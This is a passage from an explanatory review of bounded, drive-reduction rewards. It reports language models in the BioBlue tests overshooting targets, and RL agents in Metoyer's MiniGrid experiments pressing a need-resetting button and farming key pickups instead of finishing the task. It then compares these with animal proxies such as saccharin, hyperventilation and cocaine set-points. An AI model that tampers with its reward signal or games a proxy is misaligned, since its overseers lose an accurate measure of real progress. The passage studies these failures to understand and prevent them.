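The deep Q-network and the language model matched the hand-written rules when more was better, but did about as badly as an agent moving at random when the goal had an upper limit. Keeping the same map throughout training and testing raised the network's best score only to −72.91. These totals combine the penalties for eating too little and too much, so they do not show which the agents did. The language model had only one trial.

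*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) removed the grid, so a language model only had to keep numbers near their targets. The paper tested GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, two small models from 2024, in 10 runs of 100 steps per test. At each step the model read the current level of a quantity whose target was 100 and chose how much to consume. It then saw its reward, which was lower if the level was well above or below the target. Random changes moved the level by a few units per step. Consuming could only raise the level, so when it was too high, the model had to wait for it to drift down.

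Both models largely succeeded with one quantity. With two independent quantities, both often lost control of one. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both quantities close to target for 41 steps, then began consuming too much of the second, which ended 227 units too high. In another, it raised its consumption by 5 units at a time, with few interruptions, until it was consuming 325 units per step. The second quantity ended 10,978 units above its target, and the first only 3 above.

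*Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* (Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta) reports that models that started to overshoot usually did not recover. It gives annotated examples rather than failure rates, because averages would hide when each run went wrong, and it notes that some runs stayed on target to the end. The results therefore show that such failures happen, but not how often, and the much stronger models of 2026 may behave differently. The cause is unknown. Suggested explanations are that the models copied their own recent actions or that they fell back on maximising by default.

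The models gained nothing by overshooting, because the reward penalised it. However, they received that reward only as text and had not trained on it. Metoyer's agents, by contrast, each trained on a bounded reward for two million steps.

### Two tasks, three needs and a button

Metoyer used two tasks from MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid worlds for reinforcement learning. In DoorKey, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it must pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. The agent sees only a 7 × 7 patch of the grid around it. Its reward is nearly 1 if it finishes the task quickly, 0.1 if it uses all the available time, and 0 if it doesn't finish.

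The agent also has three needs, which Metoyer calls explore, grasp and open. Each is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5 and grows by a fixed amount every step. A view that is new in the current episode lowers the explore need by 0.1. Picking up the key brings the grasp need down to zero, and opening the door does the same for the open need. The drive is the sum of the squares of the three needs:

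D = explore² + grasp² + open²

The three needs each start at 0.5 and have a set-point of 0, so the starting drive is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. As in Keramati and Gutkin's theory, the reward for a step is the fall in drive. Metoyer adds this to the reward for the task. An agent that picks up the key at the start gets about 0.25, because the grasp need falls from 0.5 to 0. At a growth rate of 1/160 per step, an unattended need takes 80 steps to climb from 0.5 to its maximum, and at 1/40 it takes 20.

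MiniGrid gives the agent seven actions, one of which has no effect in these tasks. In half of the main comparison, Metoyer turned this action into a button that sets all three needs to zero. Pressing it gives the agent a reward equal to its current drive, so a press on the first step yields 0.75.

The needs are supposed to track progress through the task, but the button lowers them without the agent exploring or using a key or door. Pressing it is therefore a form of sensor tampering, although these needs are only numbers in a program and don't represent a physical state such as hunger or battery charge. Metoyer calls the behaviour "wireheading", a common name for an agent's interference with its own reward.

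### Why finishing the task still pays more

Section 2 showed that drive-reduction rewards telescope, so an agent's total reward from them can never exceed its starting drive. Here that limit is 0.75, with or without the button. An agent that presses the button at every step holds its needs at zero and earns exactly 0.75. An agent that never finishes the task has no other source of reward, so it can't earn more than that.

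An agent can earn both rewards by pressing the button and then finishing the task. Metoyer found the shortest solution for 200 random layouts of each task, and the longest, in DoorKey, took 26 steps. An agent that presses the button first and then follows that route finishes on step 27. The task reward is then 0.96, or 0.74 after discounting at γ = 0.99. Adding the 0.75 for the press gives about 1.49, minus a little for the needs that grow back on the way.

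For every layout and growth rate that Metoyer tested with the button, the best route that completed the task earned at least 1.462, nearly twice the most an agent could earn without finishing. On some layouts this route included one press, at the start, and on others it also included a press just before the end. So the best policy tampers only once or twice, and it also completes the task.

The button is worth very little to an agent that plays well, because the agent will relieve most of its needs anyway when it picks up the key and opens the door. Metoyer computed the exact best policy for a smaller version of DoorKey with only two of the needs. In that version, the button raised the best possible total by 0.012 at the slower growth rate and by 0.048 at the faster one.

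### What the agents learned

Metoyer trained the agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and ran each setting with 20 different random seeds. A run counted as solved if, near the end of training, the agent finished at least 90% of its episodes. Some runs used normalisation, a common technique that rescales the learning signal in each small batch of experience to a standard size.

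| Task | Growth per step | Normalisation | Solved without button | Solved with button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | On | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Overall in DoorKey, the agents solved 71 of 80 runs without the button and 2 of 80 with it. Differences this large are very unlikely to come from chance, and they appear in both tasks.

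Metoyer then replayed the trained DoorKey agents that had the button. They did very well by the measure meant to guide them: their average drive was below 0.05, compared with 0.75 at the start, and they collected between 93% and 96% of the ceiling on need rewards. But their total reward was about 0.7, less than half of what they would have earned by following a route that solved the task. In the training logs, they picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only about one in six.

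These agents chose almost at random among the seven actions, so it would be misleading to call them obsessed with the button. They had learned little beyond roughly how often to press it. They pressed it on 6% to 10% of steps when the needs grew slowly and on 19% to 27% when the needs grew quickly, compared with 14% for an agent choosing purely at random.

Metoyer also trained agents without needs, on the task reward alone. With normalisation on, these agents solved 11 of 20 DoorKey runs. Adding needs that grew at 1/160 raised the number to 20, and adding the button as well cut it to 1. In KeyCorridor, agents with only the task reward solved all 20 runs, and agents with needs and the button solved none. In both tasks, agents therefore did worse with a satisfaction signal they could reset than with no signal. This comparison isn't possible for DoorKey with normalisation off, because the agents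 trained on the task reward alone also solved none of their runs.

### Failure of incentives and failure of learning

An agent may tamper instead of doing its job because of a failure of incentives or a failure of learning. In a failure of incentives, tampering earns more reward than doing the job, so an agent that maximises its reward will tamper. In a failure of learning, doing the job earns more, but training does not produce the behaviour that earns it. Finishing the task would have roughly doubled the reward of Metoyer's agents, so theirs was a failure of learning.

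A better learning algorithm should help Metoyer's agents, because it would be more likely to find the routes that solve the task. If the fault lay in the incentives instead, a better algorithm would find the tampering sooner and stick to it more reliably.

The incentives are sound here only because Metoyer added a reward for the task. Keramati and Gutkin's agent has no such reward, only one based on its drive. If it had this button, its best policy would be to press it at every step, because that alone earns the full 0.75. The limit on the reward would not prevent this, since the agent would still choose the largest reward available. Section 7 describes theoretical agents that tamper for similar reasons.

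Boundedness does provide some protection, though less than Pihlakas hopes. It caps the reward from tampering, so a designer can exceed it with a large enough reward for the real task. If the reward from tampering had no limit, a fixed task reward might not be enough. But a larger task reward only corrects the incentives. In this experiment, Metoyer's task reward did exceed the reward from the button, and the agents still ended up with less than half of what they could have had.

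### Why the learner may have failed

Metoyer offers an explanation but says it is untested. First, an agent that acts at random already gets nearly all the reward available from its needs. In a 640-step episode it presses the button about 91 times by accident, which keeps its needs low throughout. Second, the agent mostly has only the timing of presses left to learn from its needs. Third, presses bring reward immediately and often, while a near-random agent rarely reaches the goal. Because normalisation scales each batch by the rewards in it, the frequent rewards from the button may obscure the occasional success.

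The training records fit this account. In 79 of the 80 DoorKey runs with the button, the agent reached the goal at least once, usually early in training. But of the 77 runs in which it reached the goal and later failed, only 7 showed a real rise in success followed by a decline. Most of the agents reached the goal by chance and never learned to return to it. Metoyer had expected more of them to partly learn the task and then lose it.

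The button also removes much of the guidance that the needs would otherwise give the agent, including a clear signal that the key matters. Picking up the key at the start of an episode earns a reward of about 0.25. With normalisation on and the slower growth rate, the trained agents pressed the button about once every 16 steps. Sixteen steps after a press, the grasp need has risen only to 0.1, so picking up the key earns about 0.01.

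That can't be the whole explanation, because the agents trained without needs got no reward for the key either, yet they solved 11 of 20 runs in DoorKey and all 20 in KeyCorridor. Something about the button must do harm, as the third part of Metoyer's account suggests. The natural way to test that part would be to turn normalisation off, but DoorKey agents with only the task reward learned nothing without normalisation.

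### Putting a price on the button

Metoyer next charged the agent for each press. These runs used DoorKey with slow growth and normalisation on.

| Cost per press | Runs solved | Share of steps spent pressing | Typical episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 635 steps |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 627 steps |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 35 steps |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% | 22 steps |

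A penalty of 0.1 was enough to restore the task in all 20 runs, although the agents learned more slowly than those without a button. Metoyer had predicted that only about 3 runs would succeed.

The ceiling helps to explain why the result changes so sharply between a penalty of 0.01 per press and one of 0.1. At 0.01, an agent that presses on 4.3% of steps in a 627-step episode loses about 0.27 over its 27 presses, so it can still keep up to 0.48 of the 0.75 available from its needs. At 0.1, eight presses are enough to lose more than 0.75, and 27 would lose 2.7. Near-random behaviour then results in a clear loss, and the agent has a strong reason to stop pressing. Once it stops, its needs grow again, and the key and the door regain their value.

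This fits Metoyer's calculation for the smaller version of the task, in which the best policy stops using the button once the penalty per press exceeds about 0.011. Metoyer tested no penalties between 0.01 and 0.1, so the learning agents' threshold could be anywhere in that range.

Penalizing each press works here because the program registers every press. The designer of a real system would have to know which actions count as tampering and detect each one. A designer who could do that might simply block them. A penalty is more useful when the action also has legitimate uses. For example, a robot may need to recalibrate its battery gauge now and then, and a small penalty would discourage it from doing so every few seconds.

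### Farming a need instead of resetting it

Agents without the button sometimes found another way to exploit their needs. In DoorKey, they could drop the key and pick it up again, relieving the grasp need each time. Metoyer calls this farming. It differs from tampering because the agent does pick up the key, and the program records this correctly. But the repeated pickups don't bring the agent any closer to finishing the task.

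Farming was more common when the needs grew faster. With normalisation on, no agent farmed at a growth rate of 1/160, but 9 of 20 did at 1/40 and 18 of 20 at 1/30. Those nine agents account for all the unsolved runs at 1/40 without the button.

Farming was also a poor strategy. In the runs that Metoyer examined most closely, at a growth rate of 1/20, the farmers kept their grasp need low while their other two needs rose almost to the maximum. They ended each episode with a need reward between −1.54 and −1.27. The agents had again learned a poorly rewarded strategy, so this too was a failure of learning.

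The evidence on farming gives Pihlakas's argument some support. With normalisation off, none of the 100 DoorKey agents with bounded need rewards farmed. Metoyer also tested a bonus that gave a fixed reward for each pick-up, however often the agent repeated it. All 20 agents with this bonus farmed, picking up the key about 297 times per episode and collecting a total reward of 77, while finishing the task gives at most 1. A bound on the reward removes this incentive to farm.

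Early in training, agents in KeyCorridor farmed by picking up the key many times per episode, but nearly all had stopped by the end, and every run succeeded. Metoyer had predicted that farming would persist in that task as well.

### How far the results go

Metoyer wrote down predictions before each round of experiments and later grouped them into 23 hypotheses, 9 of which failed. Besides the predictions about the price, farming in KeyCorridor and partial learning, the failures include a formula for how often agents farm and a claim that needs that grow back speed up learning. Agents whose needs never grew learned DoorKey just as fast, so the benefit of the needs came mainly from one-off rewards for the key and the door. Metoyer correctly predicted the main findings about the button. The calculations showing that a solving route always beats the ceiling came after the experiments, but they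 concern the reward and do not depend on what the agents did.

The experiments cover two small tasks and one learning algorithm, almost always with the same settings. One setting gives the agent a small reward for keeping its choices varied. The agents with the button stayed close to random, so a different value might change the outcome, but Metoyer did not test one. The button was also available at every moment and, in most runs, pressing it carried no penalty. An agent that had to search for a way to tamper would not reset its needs 91 times per episode by accident, and might learn the task before it found the exploit.

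The agents in these grid worlds cannot die. A need that reaches its maximum stays there, and an agent that fails runs out of time, so the task stands in for an animal's survival. Adding death would not by itself correct the reward for the needs because, like the animal at the crocodile's pool in section 2, an agent could press the button on its first step and die at once, and it would still have earned the full 0.75.

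## Sweetness, swallowing and carbon dioxide as stand-ins for what the body needs

Metoyer had to add a button to separate the simulated needs from progress on the task. In animals a similar separation arises without a designer, because the signals that guide eating, drinking and breathing often differ from the quantities that keep the animal alive. Taste affects how much a rat eats long before the food reaches its blood. A person who holds their breath feels an urge to breathe mainly because carbon dioxide is building up, although lack of oxygen would make them faint. Both signals are usually good guides, but a calorie-free sweetener can make taste misleading, and a few deep breaths can delay the urge to breathe.

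### Reward computed from taste

Food can take minutes or hours to change the state of the body, which is a long time to wait before finding out whether eating it was worthwhile. Keramati and Gutkin therefore have their simulated animal estimate the effect of food from its taste and smell. Write K for the amount by which a mouthful really changes the internal state H, and K̂ for the amount that its taste suggests. With D as the drive, the two rules are:

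reward = D(H) − D(H + K̂)

next internal state = H + K

The reward depends on the estimated effect, K̂, while the body changes by the true effect, K. Keramati and Gutkin's proof in section 2 therefore holds only if K̂ is an unbiased estimate of K. Otherwise, they warn, "pathological conditions could emerge".

The estimate helps the model fit some awkward facts. Dopamine neurons respond to unexpected food immediately, not after digestion. Food delivered directly into a vein is not rewarding, even though it reduces the body's need just as effectively as food taken by mouth. In the model, such food earns no reward because it has no taste.

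A biased estimate also removes the limit on drive-reduction reward. Suppose a rat is 3 units short of energy, its drive equals its deficit, and each sip of a sweet drink tastes like 1 unit. If the drink contains sugar, the first three sips each earn a reward of 1 and close the deficit. If it contains only sweetener, the rat stays 3 units short, so every sip earns 1. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, and ignoring the energy the rat burns in the meantime, the total reward is 2.71 for the sugar and 10 for the sweetener. An agent that maximised this total would never eat enough to close its deficit, because doing so would end the reward.

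### Water in the mouth and water in the stomach

Taste can also lead an animal to undervalue something it needs. In a classic experiment that Keramati and Gutkin simulate, two groups of thirsty animals learned to peck a green key that delivered water to the mouth. The experimenters then disconnected the green key and introduced a yellow one, which delivered water to the mouth for one group and the same amount through a tube into the stomach for the other. Both groups gradually stopped pecking the green key. The first group switched to the yellow key, then pecked more slowly as its thirst eased. The second group never learned to use the yellow key, even though it would have supplied the water they needed.

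The simulated agents behaved the same way. Water that bypasses the mouth has no taste, so the agents' estimate of what the yellow key provided stayed at zero, and their hydration barely changed.

Taste had much less influence on when the animals stopped. However the experimenters split each delivery between mouth and stomach, the animals stopped after the same total amount of water. Gibbs, Maddison and Rolls found a similar pattern in rhesus monkeys. When they diverted food before it could collect in the small intestine, tasting and swallowing were not enough to keep meals to a normal size. In these experiments, signals from the gut mostly ended eating or drinking and did little to help the animals learn how to get food or water.

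Rats that work for food show the same pattern. An experiment from 1962 seemed to prove that rats would press a bar for food delivered to the stomach. But the liquid diet was refrigerated, and it cooled the throat as it passed through a tube inserted in the nose. Sclafani (2016), in *Garvin L. Holman and Post-Oral Flavor Preference Conditioning*, recounts how Holman challenged the experiment's conclusion in 1968. Rats were much less likely to press for a warm diet, and the few that fed themselves successfully seemed to rely on licking and gnawing the bar. When Holman used a retractable bar, which left them little to lick, they did not press for food. They did press if each delivery came with a weak saccharin solution, although the saccharin alone was not enough to keep them pressing.

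### Saccharin, lithium and overeating

Saccharin tastes sweet but supplies no energy and passes through the body chemically unchanged. In 1950, the psychologists Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby found that it works as a reward for hungry rats in learning experiments. They argued that sweetness must be rewarding in itself, because if rats valued it only for the food that had followed it in the past, it should have lost its appeal once no food followed. This challenged Hull's theory that rewards work by reducing needs. Keramati and Gutkin answer that the taste leads the rat to overestimate how much saccharin will reduce its need.

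Gilbert (1972), in *Persistence of palatability-induced polydipsia*, tested whether the appeal of a sweet drink wears off. Twelve rats received either a 0.2% saccharin solution or a 2% sugar solution as their only drink. With unlimited food, the saccharin group drank about twice as much as they had when given water. When food was restricted to keep the rats at about 85% of their normal weight, they drank 3.7 times as much. Intake showed no long-term decline in either group, even after 38 days on restricted food.

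The taste-based model predicts the increase with hunger, since an apparent unit of energy is worth more to an animal with a larger deficit. But it fits the well-fed rats less well, because an animal at its set-point for energy has nothing to gain from more of it, and these rats still drank twice as much saccharin as water. That favours Sheffield and Roby's view that sweetness has some value of its own.

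Gilbert's rats could not choose saccharin over food, so they did not miss a meal by drinking it. Elliot Valenstein had earlier given rats a choice between saccharin, which provides no energy, and a 3% glucose solution. According to Gilbert, they preferred the glucose when they had plenty of food, but preferred the saccharin during 30 days of restricted food, when they most needed energy. Valenstein noted that this preference does not always occur, but that when it does, it may cause "avoidable starvation".

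Taste can lead an animal to drink something harmful. Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023), in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, model rats that are short of sodium. Such rats seek out salty solutions, and those that have never had lithium chloride drink it as readily as ordinary salt, probably because the nerve fibres that respond to sodium also respond to lithium. Potassium does not activate these fibres, and when the rats could choose between sodium and potassium, only about a tenth of what they drank was potassium. Lithium does not correct a sodium deficit, and researchers inject it into animals to make them feel sick.

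Keramati and Gutkin base their bonus for very tasty food, described in section 2, on evidence that drugs acting on the brain's opioid and dopamine systems make animals eat long after they have met their energy needs. In their simulation, agents that started 50 units below the set-point stopped at the set-point if they had ordinary food, but overshot it if they had tasty food with the same energy content. Agents that could choose between the two foods preferred the tasty one and also overshot.

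These agents had exact estimates of the energy in their food. They overate because the bonus outweighed the penalty for overshooting. Keramati and Gutkin assumed the bonus, so the simulation shows that such a bonus would produce overeating, but not that it causes overeating in humans.

### Learning from what happens after swallowing

An animal that relied on taste alone would never find out that a food was worthless or poisonous. Duriez and colleagues therefore let their simulated rats correct the estimate. After each drink it moves a fraction ε of the way towards the true effect:

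new K̂ = K̂ + ε(K − K̂)

With ε = 0.1, a sweetener that supplies no energy but at first seems to supply 1 unit will seem to supply 0.35 units after ten drinks and 0.04 after thirty.

Experiments on mice show that real animals make such corrections. Grove, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states*, recorded from dopamine neurons while thirsty mice drank. Many neurons responded as the mice licked, and a second wave of activity began about ten minutes after the start of drinking, when water was reaching the blood. The researchers also offered a strong salt solution, which dehydrates mice but which they will drink if they have never tried it. The solution also activated the neurons during licking, but it did not produce the second wave.

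To find out whether mice learn from the later signal, Grove and colleagues offered them two flavours. Each lick of one sent an equal volume of water into the stomach through a tube, and each lick of the other sent salt water. The mice couldn't tell from the taste which flavour would rehydrate them. After three one-hour sessions with each, they strongly preferred the flavour that had come with water, even in a test without the infusions. In a second version, the mice could drink only during the first ten minutes of each session. Silencing their dopamine neurons after those ten minutes prevented them from learning the preference.

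This is compatible with the yellow key experiment, in which the animals learned nothing from water in the stomach, because only the mice had a flavour to connect with the later effect. Grove and colleagues note that attempts to train animals to work for stomach fluid alone have failed. The later signal seems to correct the value of a taste, so it has little to act on when the animal has tasted nothing.

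Mice learn about energy in a similar way. In *A lateralized pathway for associating nutrients with flavors* (Grove, Hakimi and colleagues, 2025), each lick of a flavoured drink also sent glucose to the mouse's stomach. After six days of this, the flavour's share of what the mice drank had risen from 35% to 81%. Some neurons in the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotional learning, responded to both sugar and the calorie-free sweetener sucralose. Within a single session, their response to sucralose faded while their response to sugar held steady.

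Gilbert's rats still drank a lot of saccharin after 38 days. One possible reason, which Gilbert raises, is that their ordinary food contained a little sugar, so sweetness was never a completely false sign of energy. Another is that sweetness is rewarding in itself, in which case correcting the estimate of energy would remove only part of its appeal.

Correcting the estimate can also do damage if two substances taste alike. If a rat keeps a single estimate for everything sweet, each drink of saccharin also lowers the value it expects from sugar. Swithers and Davidson proposed a version of this idea in 2008. They hypothesized that saccharin makes sweetness a weaker predictor of energy, so sugar no longer prepares the body properly for the calories to come, and the animal regulates its energy less well.

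Gut signals are proxies too. Sclafani describes hungry mice that learned to prefer a flavour paired with a modified form of glucose that the body cannot use for energy, but not one paired with fructose, which does supply energy. The mice learned from a sensor in the intestine that binds to glucose and the modified form but not to fructose. This sensor provides a later and often better check than sweetness on the tongue, but a molecule that supplies no energy can trigger it too.

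Animals can learn that a food is harmful over longer delays, but only under certain conditions. In *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback* (2025), Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues gave mice sweetened grape drink and, 30 minutes later, an injection of lithium chloride that made them ill. Mice that had never tasted the drink developed a strong and lasting aversion after one such experience. Mice that had drunk it safely on four previous days still preferred it to water. This makes sense if familiar foods rarely cause sudden illness, but it means an animal is slow to notice when a familiar food becomes dangerous.

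### How hyperventilation delays the urge to breathe

A person holding their breath most needs a supply of oxygen to the brain, but the urge to breathe follows that supply only loosely. Baker, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *The physiology of survival*, explain that sensors in the brainstem and large arteries respond to acidity, which rises with carbon dioxide in the blood. The sensors in the arteries also respond to low oxygen, and the urge grows as the breathing muscles stay idle. But during an ordinary breath-hold, carbon dioxide is the main trigger.

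Hyperventilation means breathing faster or more deeply than the body requires. In *Effects of hyperventilation on oxygenation, apnea breaking points, diving response, and spleen*, Pernett, Bergenhed and colleagues (2023) measured its effects in 18 volunteers with little or no diving experience. The volunteers lay with their faces in cold water and held their breath as long as they could, five times with two-minute rests in between. They did one series after normal breathing and another with 15 seconds of hyperventilation before each breath-hold. The table gives averages, with gas pressures in exhaled air in millimetres of mercury (mmHg).

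| Measurement | After normal breathing | After hyperventilation |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide at the start | 29.0 | 17.4 |
| Oxygen at the start | 121.6 | 137.2 |
| First involuntary breathing movement | 89 seconds | 112 seconds |
| Length of breath-hold | 111 seconds | 133 seconds |
| Carbon dioxide at the end | 40.3 | 38.5 |
| Oxygen at the end | 89.4 | 83.4 |
| Lowest oxygen saturation of the blood | 93.6% | 90.6% |

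Fifteen seconds of hyperventilation cut carbon dioxide by 40% but raised oxygen by only 13%. Hyperventilation could add little oxygen to the blood, which is almost fully loaded during normal breathing. During the breath-hold, carbon dioxide had further to rise before it triggered a strong urge to breathe, and the first involuntary breathing movement came 23 seconds later than without hyperventilation. The volunteers ended their breath-holds at nearly the same carbon dioxide level in both series, about 40 mmHg, but they had less oxygen left by then if they had hyperventilated. Carbon dioxide was slightly lower at the end of these breath-holds, which suggests that low oxygen had begun to contribute to the urge to breathe.

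Pernett and colleagues also compared oxygen saturation in the two series at the point where the normal breath-hold ended, and it was about 96% in both. So hyperventilation had delayed the discomfort that would have made the volunteers stop, without giving them a useful reserve of oxygen.

Breath-holding after hyperventilation became more dangerous with repetition. The average breath-hold lengthened from 111 seconds on the first attempt to 152 on the fifth, while the lowest saturation fell from 94.0% to 86.7%. Four of the 18 volunteers reached 75% or less on the fifth attempt. After normal breathing, the breath-holds also grew longer, but the lowest saturation did not fall.

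Nobody in the experiment fainted, and the average volunteer's oxygen stayed far above dangerous levels. *Effects of hyperventilation on repeated breath-holding while in a fasting state* (2024) cites a theoretical limit for consciousness of about 27 mmHg of oxygen in the arteries, and notes that trained divers have reached about 20 at the end of a breath-hold. But the volunteers were lying still, and swimming uses oxygen much faster. Baker and colleagues explain that oxygen levels fall more steeply as muscles draw more oxygen from the blood and the lungs have less to replace it. A swimmer can then lose consciousness very soon after first feeling the urge to breathe.

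Baker describes how this nearly killed his son George in 2022. George had been swimming about 25 metres at a time underwater in a hotel-style communal pool, and he hyperventilated a little before a final attempt. He seemed to come up for air, then slowed and sank. Baker pulled him out, and George recovered, but only because somebody had been watching.

### Depth and the return to the surface

Depth can hide a shortage of oxygen until the diver comes up. At 10 metres, the surrounding pressure is twice that at the surface, which doubles the pressure of the oxygen in the lungs and helps it pass into the blood. *Arterial Blood Gas Analysis in Breath-Hold Divers at Depth* (2018) reports the expected rise in arterial oxygen pressure in four of six divers at 40 metres. The other two had lower pressures than predicted, perhaps because parts of their lungs had collapsed.

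Suppose a diver at 10 metres has used so much oxygen that its pressure in the lungs is down to 50 mmHg, which is still enough to stay conscious. At the surface, the same oxygen would exert only 25 mmHg, even if the diver used none on the way up. As the diver nears the surface, oxygen can flow from the blood into the lungs, and the diver may black out. If the diver hyperventilated before the dive, the urge to breathe may have come too late to prompt an earlier ascent.

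Counts of the resulting deaths are several years old and incomplete. Pernett and colleagues cite 175 deaths linked to breath-hold diving in Australia between 2001 and 2013, and investigators attributed 22 of them to blackout from lack of oxygen. An earlier Australian review, cited by Baker and colleagues, attributed 15 of 60 snorkelling deaths to blackout. The Divers Alert Network, a diving safety organisation, recorded 726 breath-hold diving deaths worldwide between 2004 and 2017 but did not state how many involved blackout. Pernett and colleagues think the true number of blackout deaths is higher than recorded.

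The evidence that hyperventilation causes blackouts comes mainly from case reports and physiology. One study of expert divers found no added risk when they hyperventilated before holding their breath at rest. Experts may recognise other signs of low oxygen, and Pernett and colleagues suggest that being more sensitive to it may protect them. Recreational divers have less experience and often dive repeatedly with short rests, the pattern that produced the lowest oxygen saturations in the experiment.

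### A false reading and a late alarm

Saccharin produces a false reading of what an animal has taken in. It tastes sweet, as sugar does, but doesn't supply the energy that sugar would. This resembles sensor tampering, except that the animal does not alter its sensor but consumes a substance that happens to fit its sweetness receptors.

Hyperventilation is harder to classify. The carbon dioxide sensors accurately detect a real fall in the gas. If carbon dioxide is the regulated variable, the diver has pushed it below its normal value, which does not create an urge to breathe. Hyperventilation counts as sensor tampering only if one treats carbon dioxide as the body's reading of its oxygen supply. On that view, the diver has greatly improved the reading while hardly changing the supply.

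Neither the rat nor the swimmer has to intend any deception. A rat doesn't know about calories, and a swimmer may hyperventilate from anxiety without noticing. Swimmers who hyperventilate on purpose usually want to stay underwater longer, and because they succeed, the practice looks like an improvement in skill.

The two errors also differ in how easily experience can correct them. A mouse that drinks salt water becomes thirstier, survives, and can learn to avoid it after one experience. A diver who blacks out alone will probably drown. Until then, every dive after hyperventilation gives the diver more time and less discomfort, so the diver learns that hyperventilating works. This is a real example of the problem a referee raised about Keramati and Gutkin's agents, which cannot learn from a state that kills them.

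### Why the body relies on such signals

Taste is faster than signals from the blood. Grove and colleagues' mice drank for five minutes, and the signal that water had reached their blood began about ten minutes after they started drinking. A mouse that waited for that signal before deciding whether to keep drinking might lose its chance at the water. Taste also comes from the food in the mouth, while a later change in the blood could come from anything the animal has recently eaten.

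Carbon dioxide has a different advantage. The body produces it as it uses oxygen, so when a person starts from normal breathing, carbon dioxide rises as oxygen falls. Oxygen saturation is a poor early warning because it stays almost level at first and then drops steeply. In the normal breath-holds, it was still about 96% when the volunteers gave up. An alarm triggered only by a large fall in saturation would leave much less time to reach air.

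These signals also use few of the body's resources and are accurate nearly all the time in the conditions that shaped them. Until chemists discovered saccharin in 1879, a strongly sweet taste was usually a sign of sugar. The Ama, professional divers in Japan and Korea, do not hyperventilate before diving, and they rarely report blackouts, though they may make more than 100 dives in a session. Natural selection has little opportunity to replace a signal that fails mainly when people do something unusual, especially if the alternative would be slower in everyday use.

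Technology can add a second signal that the body lacks. Pernett and colleagues suggest a monitor that would track a diver's oxygen saturation across a series of dives and alert the diver when a longer rest is needed. A finger reading is still a proxy for oxygen in the brain, but taking a few deep breaths before a dive would not keep it high as the diver's oxygen ran out.

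## Targets and alarms that shift: cocaine and low blood sugar

Tolerance drift can hide a harmful state, and it can also make a healthy state register as a deficit. If a set-point rises from 100 to 200, an animal at 200 no longer has an error, but an animal at 100, which used to be on target, now has an error of 100.

Alarm thresholds can drift too. If the body reacts to low blood sugar only below a certain threshold, a drop in that threshold can remove the warning while blood sugar stays just as low. Doctors see this in people with diabetes who no longer notice when their blood sugar is low. Some researchers use a similar drift, in the set-point itself, to explain why cocaine users take more over time.

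### Rats with one hour or six hours of cocaine a day

Rats that can press a lever for cocaine begin each session with a burst of presses and then settle into a steady rhythm, taking less than they could. If the experimenter makes each infusion weaker, the rats press more often, so their total intake stays about the same. This suggests that they are defending a preferred level of the drug's effect.

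Ahmed and Koob (1999), in *Long-lasting increase in the set point for cocaine self-administration after escalation*, tested whether that level can change. They trained two groups of rats for one hour a day, with 250 micrograms of cocaine per injection, then gave one group six hours a day and kept the other at one. After 22 sessions, they tried four doses between 31.25 and 250 micrograms. They also shortened the enforced pause after each response to 4 seconds so that it would not limit how fast the rats could take the drug.

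Both groups kept their intake fairly constant across the doses, which requires about eight times as many injections at the lowest dose as at the highest. But the rats with long access took nearly twice as much cocaine as the others. When Ahmed and Koob cut the long-access rats back to one hour, their intake fell very slowly and was still elevated two months later. Ahmed and Koob concluded that these rats' set-point for cocaine had risen.

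Intake would also double if the set-point had stayed the same and each microgram of cocaine had lost half its effect. But after their intake has escalated, rats keep dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, considerably higher than before, so they are not just making up for a drug that now raises dopamine less. The brain's response to dopamine could still have weakened.

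### A set-point that rises with use

*Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder* (Keramati, Durand and colleagues, 2017) adds a moving set-point to the drive-reduction theory described in section 2. In the model, cocaine quickly raises an internal variable h, which then falls as the body clears the drug. An infusion is rewarding if it brings h closer to the set-point h*, and the simulated rat plans its lever presses to get this reward.

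The set-point, h*, follows a separate, slower rule. Each infusion raises it by an amount that depends on the dose, and it gradually falls back when there is no cocaine. It normally starts at 100 and cannot fall below that or rise above 200.

A simplified version with invented rates shows why the length of access matters. Suppose h* rises by 1.4 units for each hour of access and falls by 0.2 units for each hour without the drug, but never below 100.

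| Daily access | Rise during access | Possible fall during the rest of the day | Lasting change per day, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.4 | 4.6 | 0 |
| 3 hours | 4.2 | 4.2 | 0 |
| 6 hours | 8.4 | 3.6 | +4.8 |
| 12 hours | 16.8 | 2.4 | +14.4 |

The set-point reaches its ceiling of 200 in about three weeks with six hours of access a day, and in one week with twelve. Simulations by Keramati and colleagues show the same pattern, with no escalation at one or three hours and faster escalation at twelve hours than at six. Experiments on rats have also found that intake does not escalate below a minimum length of access.

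With three hours of access a day, the set-point's rise and fall cancel out, whatever its level. Keramati and colleagues therefore predict that this schedule will not cause escalation in a rat that has only had short access, but will keep intake high in a rat that has already escalated. Two rats on the same schedule could then defend different targets because of their histories.

A higher set-point takes more cocaine to maintain, because the body clears the drug faster when there is more of it. If the body removes a constant fraction per minute, holding h at 200 takes twice as much cocaine as holding it at 100. This is close to the difference Ahmed and Koob observed, but the limits of 100 and 200 are assumptions of the model, so the match is only weak evidence for the model.

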